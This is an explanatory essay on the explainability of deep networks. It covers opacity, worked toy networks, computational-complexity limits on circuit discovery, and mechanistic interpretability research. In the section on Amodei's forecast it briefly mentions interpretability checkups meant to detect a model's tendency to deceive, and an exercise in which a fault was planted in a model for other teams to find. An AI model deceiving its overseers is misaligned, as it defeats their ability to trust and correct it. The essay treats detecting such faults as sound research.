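# Whether deep learning systems can be explained after the fact, and why performance tends to displace explanation

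## What it would mean to explain a trained network

A deep learning system is a computer program built around an artificial neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic steps. A person writes the rules of an ordinary program, but the numbers that govern a neural network's arithmetic come from training on examples. Such networks label medical scans, translate text and write software. Their developers can look up every number inside them and still be unable to say why a network gave one answer and not another. A research field called explainable AI tries to provide these explanations. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) argues that the difficulty arises because developers choose the network's general design, the training procedure and the data, but not the final values of the numbers, and so do not wholly determine how the system solves its problem.

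### How a network computes and what training does

A network consists of units in layers. Each unit takes the numbers coming from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. In the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed in the 1950s, that function was a threshold: the output is 1 if the weighted sum exceeds a set value and 0 if it does not, as the review *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* (2023) recounts. Many modern networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum alone and turns a negative one into zero:

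a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the constant, and a the unit's activation. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, compares such functions to a simple tax system, which is easy to understand. The bend at zero still matters, because without it any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

A very small network shows how much and how little the arithmetic tells. Søgaard describes a sorting task in which red cylinders and blue boxes get the label 1, while red boxes and blue cylinders get the label 0. A decision tree, which is a nest of if-then rules, does this in a line or two that anyone can read. Three units can do it as well. Let x₁ be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and let x₂ be 1 for a cylinder and 0 for a box. Two middle units compute

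a₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
a₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and an output unit computes y = 1 − a₁ + 2a₂.

| Object | x₁ | x₂ | a₁ | a₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cylinder | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Red box | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue cylinder | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anyone can check the table by hand, but the formulas don't show what the weights are for. Someone who had only the formulas could not discover that the inputs stood for colour and shape, since the same arithmetic would check whether two light switches are in the same position. The method also takes a moment to work out. The first middle unit counts how many inputs are 1, the second comes on only when both are, and the output unit combines the two so that the label is 1 exactly when the inputs agree. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes full-sized networks in the same way,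 as fully transparent mathematically but largely unintelligible in their meaning.

Training finds the weights. Suppose the 2 in the output formula had started at 1.5. The red cylinder would then get 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5 where the right answer is 1. Take the squared difference, 0.25, as the error. Raising the weight lowers this error, and the slope of the error with respect to the weight is −1 at this point. The training rule moves each weight a small distance against its slope:

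new weight = old weight − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.1, the weight becomes 1.6, the output 0.6 and the error 0.16. The next step takes the weight to 1.68, and further steps bring it closer to 2. Real training does this for all the weights at once, on small batches of examples, using a method called backpropagation to compute the slopes. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the procedure is not mysterious, and that students in a first course on machine learning often have to program it themselves. The procedure depends only on the error. The weight ends near 2 because 2 removes the error, and nobody writes down at any stage that this weight offsets the count when both inputs are on.

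Large language models have tens or hundreds of billions of such numbers. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, holds that nobody can verify the weights in the middle layers, because many different settings would make equally accurate predictions. But Zednik notes that developers ordinarily have the values, and he is surely right, since they can know which setting is stored in the file even if others would have done as well. Páez makes a better point when he adds that even a person who could see all the weights would not know how to interpret them in terms of the original inputs.

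### Four things one might want explained

"Explain the network" can mean several things. Take a network that labels X-rays as showing a tumour or not.

A patient may ask why the network labelled her scan as it did. She is asking about a single output, and many existing techniques address such questions by finding the parts of the input that affected that output.

An engineer at the hospital may ask how the network distinguishes tumours from scar tissue in general. This question is about the mechanism behind a kind of behaviour, so an answer has to hold for scans that nobody has taken yet. One common approach is to build a simpler model that gives nearly the same outputs. However, Páez, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, observes that such a model always gets the network's behaviour wrong in some cases, because a simpler model that matched it perfectly would make the network unnecessary.

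One can also ask how training produced that mechanism. Søgaard illustrates the difference with a doctor, who might tell a patient that the patch in the corner of the X-ray looks like a tumour, or that her symptoms match those of past patients who had cancer. He defines the two kinds of opacity separately and gives an example of a model with only the first. No one could follow how a naive Bayes classifier (a simple statistical model) with a billion parameters makes a prediction, but anyone could compute any one of its parameters from the training data. It is harder to trace how training shaped a neural network. Two networks trained on the same data will owe their behaviour to different examples if they start from different random weights or receive the data in different orders.

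Finally, a medical researcher may want to learn something about tumours. Whether networks help with that is disputed. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a model's complexity is not what limits the understanding it gives of the world. Boge (2021), in *Two Dimensions of Opacity and the Deep Learning Predicament*, takes deep networks to be non-explanatory tools of prediction, and Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, looks for the conditions under which they do provide explanatory understanding. This dispute is separate from the question of explaining the network, since a person could understand every weight in a network and still not know why tumours grow. The subject here is the network itself, including its single outputs, its mechanisms and the training that produced them.

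### Epistemic opacity

The obstacle is usually called opacity, and most philosophers start from a definition developed in work on computer simulation. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. He calls it *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Further study could remove ordinary opacity, but it could not remove essential opacity for any being with our limits.

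Zednik takes "impossible" here to mean impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power, so better techniques can reduce what people cannot know. Humphreys's own discussion gives this reading some support. He says that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand the computations in a simulation. He also allows that the opacity between the model and its application would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists now solve only by brute calculation. Calling networks opaque today therefore leaves open whether they must remain so.

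The definition also depends on which elements count as relevant. Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), recast it in terms of the steps of a justification: a process is opaque to someone who lacks access to those steps and cannot survey them. These two conditions usually go together, but the developer of a trained network has access to every multiplication and still cannot survey them all. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's similar remark that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise temperature or turbulence. Recognising them would take a description at the right level, which more tape would not provide.

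Zednik holds that the right level of explanation depends on who is asking. An element is relevant if the person can cite it to explain something, so an engineer repairing a loan-assessment system may need its internal variables, while a rejected applicant needs an account in terms of income and credit. The same network may therefore be opaque to one of them but not to the other.

### What hindsight asks for

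*Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* quotes an editorial in *The Guardian* from New Year's Day 2019 that compares neural networks with passenger jets. When an airliner crashes, the editorial argued, investigators can in theory reconstruct all the small steps that led to the disaster and understand why each one happened and how it led to the next. Programmers can debug conventional software in the same way, even when the interactions between its parts are very complicated. But neural networks "can't even in principle be debugged that way".

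The editorial conflates recovering the steps of a computation with understanding why each step occurred and what it contributed. If a developer has kept the weights, the input and any random choices made along the way, rerunning the computation yields every intermediate number, which is a fuller record than any flight recorder holds. Understanding the steps is a different problem for a network than for an aircraft. People designed the aircraft in detail, so an investigator can compare what a valve did with what it was for. Nobody gave the network's weights a function that an investigator could look up, so an explanation in hindsight has to work that function out after training, or show that the behaviour can be understood without it. The editorial calls the reconstruction impossible only for networks "in their natural state", which leaves room for tools that might change matters.

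Some philosophers would accept the bare record as an explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that added complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but no less of an explanation. If an output follows from the weights and the input, then they explain it, however many weights there are. By that standard, networks are already explicable. But Erasmus and colleagues also think that most calls for "explainability" are calls for something people can understand, which a crash investigation also provides. Explicability in the sense meant here therefore requires an explanation that people can find, check and understand.

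### The parts of an explanation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithms inside a trained network from its weights and activations. A *feature* is a pattern of activations that represents one property of the input or of the computation. In the sorting network, the activation of the second middle unit represents "red and cylindrical". A *circuit* is a set of connected components that carries out an identifiable part of the computation, as the three sorting units do. In a large network, a circuit is usually a small fraction of the whole.

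A feature need not match any word people have. Humphreys later described deep networks as suffering from "representational opacity", which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses. He and Ramón Alvarado asked whether some of the networks' representations might be permanently unknowable. Another difficulty is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, so a single unit responds to unrelated things. Examining units one at a time is therefore misleading, and researchers use other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the features.

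An *intervention* changes or removes an internal component to see whether the output changes as an explanation predicts. A second three-unit network shows why this is useful. Its middle units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), and its output is 1 minus their sum. It gives the same four labels as the first network, so no test of the outputs on the four objects could tell them apart. But it uses a different method, in which one middle unit comes on for red boxes, the other comes on for blue cylinders, and either one lowers the output from 1 to 0. If the second middle unit is fixed at zero in both networks, the first network gives the wrong output for the red cylinder (−1), and the second gives the wrong output for the blue cylinder (1). Someone who had confused the two methods would have predicted the wrong error.

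### Two separate claims

The first claim is that deep learning systems are hard to explain even after they have been trained and their behaviour has been recorded. The second is that developers tend to settle for systems that work and let explanation lag behind.

The attitude in the second claim is a form of instrumentalism, which here means judging a system by how well it performs and not by whether anyone understands its workings. Philosophers of science use the same word for the doctrine that scientists should ultimately judge theories only by their predictive accuracy, but a developer can be an instrumentalist about software without holding any view about scientific theories. Jones (2018), in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, traces the attitude back to statistics and pattern recognition after the Second World War, when many researchers in those fields valued prediction over models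 they could interpret. The machine-learning theorist Vladimir Vapnik, whom Jones cites, contrasted realism, which aims to understand how the data arise, with instrumentalism, which aims only to find the function that fits them best.

Neither claim implies the other. The sorting network is easy to explain, but a company could sell it for years without anyone examining how it works, because nobody had a reason to. It is also possible that no method can explain large networks, in which case developers who put explanation first would understand their networks no better than developers who ignored it. The present shortage of explanations is therefore weak evidence for either claim alone, since it could come from the difficulty of the task, a lack of effort, or both.

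## The case that no usable explanation exists

Pessimists about explaining large networks make three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that no short explanation exists, because a network's behaviour is too irregular to summarise. The second is that a good explanation may exist, but nobody could find it with realistic amounts of time and computing power. The third is that researchers could find an explanation and still fail to understand it. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a proof that finding an explanation would take too long does not show whether one exists.

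### Terabytes and paragraphs

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that an advanced model probably has no short explanation. Such a model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is closer to a paragraph, which takes up less than a kilobyte. For a model with a trillion two-byte weights, a one-kilobyte explanation would be two billion times smaller than the weights. If so short a text captured what the model does, they reason, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in a 2018 interview that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

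Counting the possible descriptions makes the argument look even stronger. One kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are at most 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ different one-kilobyte texts. Two terabytes of weights have 2 to the power of 16 trillion possible settings, so almost none of those settings can have a unique one-kilobyte description.

But training does not pick settings at random, and size alone does not determine how long an explanation must be. A table with a trillion entries could have a 1 wherever the row and column numbers add up to an even number, and a 0 everywhere else. That one rule describes the whole table, whereas a table of the same size that recorded a trillion coin tosses would almost certainly have no description much shorter than itself. Likewise, an engineer could train a network with a million middle units to sort the red and blue objects of the previous section, and its behaviour on them would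 still follow a one-line rule. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves mention that models often keep much the same behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that there is less to explain than the size of the file would indicate.

A short description of a network may also explain nothing. The rules of Go, the training program and the starting value of the random-number generator completely determine a network that learned the game only by playing against itself. Together they can take up far less space than the network's weights, but nobody could tell from reading them why the network made a particular move.

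It is also doubtful that a short explanation implies a smaller model, because an explanation doesn't have to perform the network's computation. "This unit responds to wheels" is useful to someone who can already recognise wheels, even though it leaves out the thousands of numbers the network uses to detect them. Hinton's remark has the same gap. Programmers' failure to write simple rules for spotting pedestrians is good evidence that no handful of rules will do, but it doesn't exclude a few thousand rules of moderate complexity, built on features that no programmer thought of defining. It is also weak evidence about whether single outputs can be explained. "The network took a mannequin in a shop window for a pedestrian" could be a true and useful explanation of one mistake, even if the general rule for pedestrians is extremely long.

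Hendrycks and Hiscott have a stronger argument about rare cases. They argue that much of a model's complexity serves situations in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and that a summary will leave those situations out. If a summary correctly predicted 99.9% of the answers of a system that handled a billion requests a day, it would still be wrong a million times a day, quite possibly in the cases where errors do the most harm. They also cite the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that explaining encourages learners to look for general patterns and so to overlook exceptions. This is a strong argument against using a one-paragraph summary to predict how a model will behave. It is a weaker argument against explaining a failure afterward, because the investigator already knows which rare case occurred and needs to explain only that one.

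### Processes with no shortcut

A deeper reason for pessimism is that a network's computation may have no simpler equivalent. Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) bases this argument on *computational irreducibility*. A process is irreducible if nobody can work out its outcome with much less effort than running it. A planet's orbit is reducible, since an astronomer can calculate its position in a thousand years without following it day by day. Wolfram's standard examples of irreducible processes are cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each cell repeatedly takes a new colour based on its own colour and its neighbours' colours. Very simple rules can produce patterns so intricate that the only way to learn what happens at step 1,000 seems to be to carry out the first 999.

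Wolfram wanted to see whether training exploits such processes. He replaced neural networks with grids that he calls rule arrays, in which every position follows one of two simple rules. A training program changed the rule at one random position at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse. One task was to produce a pattern that died out after exactly 50 steps. The program succeeded, and repeated searches with different random changes reached different arrangements, most with no recognisable plan. A person can solve the task by placing one copy of the second rule in the right position, but the random search normally missed that solution. In another experiment, 50,000 changes produced an array that came close to computing a given mathematical function, again by no method that Wolfram could identify.

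Wolfram concludes that training finds complicated processes that happen to give the right results, rather than building mechanisms. He compares this to building a wall from whatever stones were lying around, where the builder could explain the wall's pattern only by saying that those were the stones. He therefore expects no "general narrative explanation" of what a trained system does, although anyone can trace its steps.

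The most valuable part of this is the experiment with the 50-step pattern, which shows that training can produce a tangled solution to a simple task even when a simple one exists. So even if someone wrote down a neat rule for recognising pedestrians, we could not assume that any network used it. The evidence for the wider conclusion is weaker. Wolfram infers that his trained arrays are irreducible because they look complicated and he sees no plan in them, but he has not proved it, and a person can fail to see a plan that is there. His arrays are also tiny, and he trained these by making random changes, whereas developers ordinarily use the slope of the error to choose each change.

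Even if a network is irreducible, anyone with a copy can predict a single output by running it, because a network with 100 layers finishes after 100 layers of arithmetic. Irreducibility would prevent a shortcut to the answers on the vast number of inputs that nobody has run. The problem is worse for a model that spends hours acting on websites or in other software, because each action changes what the model receives next, so predicting its behavior would also require a copy of its surroundings.

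Once a run is over, however, its outcome is known. A biologist who could not have forecast that a certain mussel would take over a lake may still be able to establish how it did. The absence of a shortcut to the outcome does not rule out an account of the main causes, so Wolfram's denial that there will be a high-level answer to "why" does not follow from irreducibility alone. Every irreducible system also contains pockets of reducibility, he says, as a gas does when its countless collisions add up to smooth large-scale behaviour. He doubts that the pockets in a trained network will match anything people want to know about, but only research on actual networks can settle whether they do.

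### The no-coincidence conjecture

The opposite expectation, that an explanation does exist, also has a precise form. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Nobody has proved that all ten digits appear equally often in π, but mathematicians believe it because a surplus of 3s would need a reason and there is no sign of one. A trained network is similarly surprising because its error is far lower than that of a network with random weights. The centre's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a mathematical statement of the principle for a restricted class of computations.

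The statement concerns reversible circuits, which turn one string of 3*n* bits into another and never send two inputs to the same output. Say that a circuit has property P if no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. Take *n* = 10. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of them would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so one would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance of there being none is

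(1 − 2⁻¹⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ e^(−1024) ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴⁵

Some circuits have the property all the same. A circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones, and that one fact explains why property P holds. The conjecture is that there is always such a reason, and that it can be put in a form a computer can check. More exactly, there is a checking program that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the size of its input), takes a circuit and a string of advice, and meets two conditions:

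- For every circuit with property P, there is some advice, of length polynomial in the size of the circuit, that makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes the program accept.

The advice serves as the explanation, but it need not be a proof. For example, a circuit that leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any pattern has property P with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. The unchanged bits therefore make P plausible without proving it, and the program may accept on that basis. The Alignment Research Center calls estimates of this sort heuristic explanations. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes them as starting from the assumption that a system has no structure and being revised for any structure that someone identifies.

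The allowance for error matters because if the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. NP = coNP would mean roughly that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. Its proposers suspect that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics are not enough to prove it. They might also have to revise it. They dropped an earlier version, about circuits that output 1 on every input, partly because a program could pass the test by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. Hilton, writing for the organisation, says they would have to abandon the current version if more than a tiny fraction of random reversible circuits turned out to have property P, since the property would then be no great coincidence. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence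 Conjecture*, a post of March 2025, proves that the conjecture can be strengthened under an extra assumption, but this does not make the original more certain.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) bring the conjecture closer to deep learning in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They looked for random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, so that a striking pattern among the outputs would be unlikely. They proved that very wide random networks behave this way exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over inputs drawn from a standard bell curve. The ReLU function averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so it meets this condition only if one subtracts that amount. These networks are a promising setting for the conjecture, but the result concerns random networks and is no evidence that trained ones have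 explanations.

The conjecture conflicts with Wolfram's picture of processes that just happen to work. It conflicts much less with Hendrycks and Hiscott, because by a "short" explanation they mean a paragraph, while the conjecture allows any length polynomial in the size of the circuit. For a network with a trillion weights, even the square of the size would be 10²⁴ characters. The Alignment Research Center thinks advice not much longer than the circuit would probably be enough, but for that network it would still take up terabytes. Every surprising fact about a network could therefore have an explanation while none of the important explanations fits on a page.

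Some facts may also have only a partial explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs, where one would expect 50%. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and by chance about 502 of their 1,024 combinations give a 1. The dependence on ten bits is structure that someone could explain, but the count of 1s has no explanation beyond a check of all 1,024 cases. Large networks may well be similar, with general rules for most inputs and a long list of exceptions that can't be summarised.

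### Whether anyone could find it

Even if an explanation exists, it is of little use if finding it would take longer than a human lifetime. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard the search is for plain layered networks. One basic problem is to find a small *sufficient circuit*, which is a set of units, no larger than a chosen size, that still gives the network's output for one particular input when all the other units are removed. A network with 1,000 units has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, so a computer checking a billion sets a second would need more than eight million years to try them all.

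Testing the units one by one does not solve this problem. In the first sorting network of the previous section, the output for the red cylinder was 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, and removing the second middle unit changed it to −1. Removing the first instead would give 3, so each unit looks indispensable, but removing both gives 1 again. (Adolfi and colleagues require a sufficient circuit to connect input to output, which the output unit alone does not do, but the same problem can occur in larger networks where the remaining units do connect them.) An explanation that fits one case may also fail on others. With both middle units removed, the network gives 1 for every object, which is right for the red cylinder and the blue box but wrong for the other two.

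Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. This means a proposed answer is quick to check, but a method that always found one quickly could also quickly solve many other problems that have no known fast method. Most computer scientists think no such method exists. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, even checking an answer becomes hard, since 100 yes-or-no inputs have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. That version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder still.

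| What the researcher asks for | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A small set of units that reproduces the output | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A small set of units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of units that every sufficient circuit draws on | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one unit known to be essential to it | Fast | Open |
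| Units that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Fast | Open |

"NP-hard" in the table means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Sufficient circuits remain hard to find even in shallow networks, or when the circuit itself is small. In general, a fast method cannot guarantee a result close to the smallest circuit either. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves an even more discouraging result for models of biological neural circuits, where it is hard to come within a logarithmic factor of the smallest set of neurons that suffices for a behaviour.

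Explaining a single output is also hard. Suppose a patient asks why a network labelled her scan as it did. One good answer would be the smallest set of input features that guarantees the label whatever values the other features take. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet, Pérez and colleagues, 2020) had already studied such questions about inputs, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding this smallest set is NP-hard even for networks with only one hidden layer.

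The fast problems in the table are more modest but still worth solving. To find a sufficient circuit with one essential unit, a researcher can delete units one at a time until the output first changes. The units left just before that deletion make up the circuit, and the unit deleted at that step is essential to it. This takes at most one run of the network per unit. The circuit may contain many unnecessary units, and it may fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think existing tools succeed largely because they solve easier problems like this one. Their example is a program by Arthur Conmy and colleagues that removes components one at a time whenever the effect on behaviour is small.

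All these hardness results concern the worst case. Mathematicians prove a problem hard by showing how to encode instances of another hard problem as networks, and these networks need not resemble any that training produces. Satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Programs routinely solve large instances of it that arise in practice. The NP-complete problems in the table can be converted into satisfiability problems, so researchers could use the same programs on them.

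Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful internal structure, but think the evidence so far is against it. Different search methods often give different circuits for the same behaviour, and the circuits often fail on cases that researchers didn't test. This evidence is indirect, since poor methods would produce the same results even in networks that were easy to analyse. The theorems do establish that no fast method can work on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Anyone who promises a general solution therefore has to say what makes trained networks easier to analyse than the worst case.

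*Competing with sampling* includes a version of the Alignment Research Center's hypothesis in which a second program runs alongside training and builds an explanation as the structure forms. The center conjectures that this need take no longer than the training itself, up to a constant factor. If so, the total computation might be about double, which would be expensive for a large model but would not take anything like eight million years. No such program exists yet for large networks. The proposal suggests that the best time to look for an explanation may be during training, and that someone who starts with only the finished weights lacks useful information.

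### Whether anyone could understand it

The Alignment Research Center is optimistic that explanations exist and can be found, but its researchers do not expect people to understand them. They think a full explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. If an explanation ran to two terabytes of ordinary text, reading it at 250 words a minute without breaks would take about 2,500 years. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, also thinks there may be no succinct or humanly comprehensible description of what deep networks compute, and asks whether science should then relax its demand for one.

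The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that advanced systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the accurate explanations. An explanation has to leave things out to be comprehensible, but these omissions make it less accurate. The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi argues in *Beyond Human* (2021) that deep networks form abstractions that do not follow human ways of representing the world, so the two are incommensurable, or without a common measure. If she is right, even a very short explanation might be unintelligible, because people would lack the concepts to state it.

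Yampolskiy's dilemma is less serious if people can understand an explanation in parts. The Linux operating system has tens of millions of lines of code, and no programmer knows them all. When a file fails to save, an engineer can still find out why by studying the code that handles files and relying on the documented behaviour of the rest. Her explanation of the fault leaves out most of the system, but nothing in it is false.

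People can understand an operating system despite its length because programmers divided it into parts with narrow, documented connections. Nobody divided a neural network in that way. Nguyen points out that mature sciences can usually assign a question to a level, such as the atom or the cell, whereas in deep learning it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from individual units, interactions between layers, the training data or some mixture. Researchers have to take networks apart to find out whether they have parts that can be understood separately.

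People acquire new concepts, which complicates Fazi's argument. The lack of a human counterpart for a feature today does not prove that people could never form the concept. Physicists had no notion of electron spin before the 1920s, and they learned to use it by working out how it relates to things they could measure. A feature with no name in any language could become familiar in the same way, if researchers could establish which inputs activate it and what it changes later in the network. This may not work for some features, and a large network may have too many for anyone to learn.

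Hendrycks and Hiscott support their pessimism by comparing models to people. A driver often can't say why she chose one parking space over the one beside it, because too many small influences went into the choice, and a model of similar complexity may be no easier to explain. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a researcher can rerun a network with one influence removed as often as she likes, while the driver has to rely on introspection and can't repeat her choice under the same controlled conditions.

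An explanation that no person understands could still be useful. *Competing with sampling* describes a program that classifies a model's outputs as catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once. Suppose each condition holds once in a million times, and an analysis of the internal structure shows that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophic output is then 10⁻¹⁸. Ordinary testing would need about 10¹⁸ trials to measure that chance, but measuring the three conditions separately takes only about three million. People can follow the explanation in this simple example. For real networks, the Alignment Research Center wants an algorithm that can use an explanation nobody could follow to produce the same kind of estimate. An engineer could then learn how likely a model is to fail without understanding why it would. The center's researchers have made progress on random networks and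 on trained networks with two layers.

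## The case that networks can be reverse-engineered

The Alignment Research Center would accept an explanation that only a computer could use. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want one that people can follow, and they hope to get it by taking networks apart, as an engineer takes apart a rival's product to learn how it works.

### What the optimists assume

People who think networks can be reverse-engineered start with how much access researchers have to them. Someone who has a network's weights can read or change any part of it, while a neuroscientist can record only a small fraction of the cells in a living brain and can seldom switch off exactly one of them. This access lets researchers test almost any explanation they think of, though it doesn't prove that an understandable one exists.

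Optimists also expect training to produce parts that people can study separately, since access would not help much if every part of a network did a little of everything. Chris Olah, one of the field's founders, and his colleagues set out this idea in *Zoom In* (2020), a paper on networks that recognise images. They proposed that networks consist of features and circuits, and that similar ones recur in different networks.

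One example from that period appears in Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Researchers found a unit that responded to cars, and traced part of its response to units that detected wheels below the body of the car. This explanation can be tested. If it is right, removing the wheel detectors should weaken the unit's response to cars, and the unit should respond less to a picture of a car with its wheels on the roof.

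*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) describes universality as the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data will form similar circuits. If this is true, a researcher who has understood a circuit in one model can look for it in the next. Otherwise, she has to start again with every new model, and perhaps with every new training run of the same model.

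### A scan or a complete account

Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, hopes for an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to deceive. He would "bet strongly" on reaching this within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. His nearer goal for Anthropic is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

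Amodei's main evidence is the speed of recent progress. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features in one commercial model and had begun to trace how some features activate others. In one exercise, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei admits that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, so the 30 million are a small fraction.

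Amodei's forecast is an extrapolation from a few good years, and he heads a company that hopes to profit from the research. Even if he is right, that would not show that anyone can explain a large network in full. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how the brain works, and a checkup for models could likewise catch many faults while most of the network remained unexplained.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao argues that researchers should still try to understand networks completely, although some others in the field have turned to more modest aims. He compares studying a model from outside to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message carries little information, and the programmer may build a misleading picture from them. A proper debugger, which displays the program's internal state, often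 reveals several wrong assumptions she hadn't noticed. He also argues that engineers who know why a safety method works can judge whether it will still work on a very different model, which they can't do if they know only that it has worked so far.

Gao thinks the field can measure its progress without an exact definition of full understanding. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with the values its explanation predicts, or scramble everything outside a proposed circuit, and see whether the model still performs as well. He reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests devised so far, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He takes this as a sign that the field has a demanding standard to work towards. As evidence of progress, he compares a circuit from 2022, which involved more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, with recent circuits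 for behaviours of similar complexity, which need about half a dozen channels and units. Gao notes that the comparison is not quite fair, because the recent circuits come from models that his team trained to be sparse.

A commenter on Gao's post objects that no one can fully understand a model, because models absorb much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it. Even someone who answered one question at a time, looking up details as needed, could be certain of an answer only after ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that would make it wrong. An engineer working on Linux can rely on its documentation for that, but a network has none. The commenter adds that when a researcher removes one component, others sometimes compensate for it, which makes experiments harder to interpret. Gao acknowledges that complete understanding may be impossible, but argues that the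 reward is large enough to justify the attempt.

### A network that adds

The best evidence for the optimists comes from much smaller networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to do addition modulo 113 and then worked out how it did the sums. Addition modulo 113 is like adding hours on a clock with 113 positions, numbered from 0 to 112, so 50 + 80 comes to 17 instead of 130.

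The network was a transformer, the design behind most large language models. A transformer has attention heads, which move information between input positions in amounts that depend on the input, and layers of ordinary units like those described earlier. This one had a single layer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU units, and a little over 200,000 weights. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The network trained on 30% of them and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly, so it could not just have stored a list of answers.

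Each number reaches the network as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 50 comes between 49 and 51. The network's first step is to look up a list of 128 values for each symbol. Training sets these values, and Nanda and colleagues found that they follow waves of a few frequencies. For a frequency *k*, the network represents the number *a* by

cos(2π*ka*/113) and sin(2π*ka*/113)

These two values are the coordinates of a point on a circle. With *k* = 14, each step from one number to the next moves the point 14/113 of a turn. The number 50 is therefore 700/113 turns from the start, which is six full turns plus 22/113 of a turn, so its point is at about 70.1°. The number 80 is nine full turns plus 103/113 of a turn from the start, so its point is at about 328.1°.

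Next the network has to combine the two. Adding two numbers on the dial amounts to adding two angles on the circle, and the standard identities for doing this are

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*
sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 50 and 80 at frequency 14, the first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786. That is the cosine of 38.2°, or 12/113 of a turn, which is where 17 lies on this circle. According to Nanda and colleagues, the attention heads and the ReLU units do this step together.

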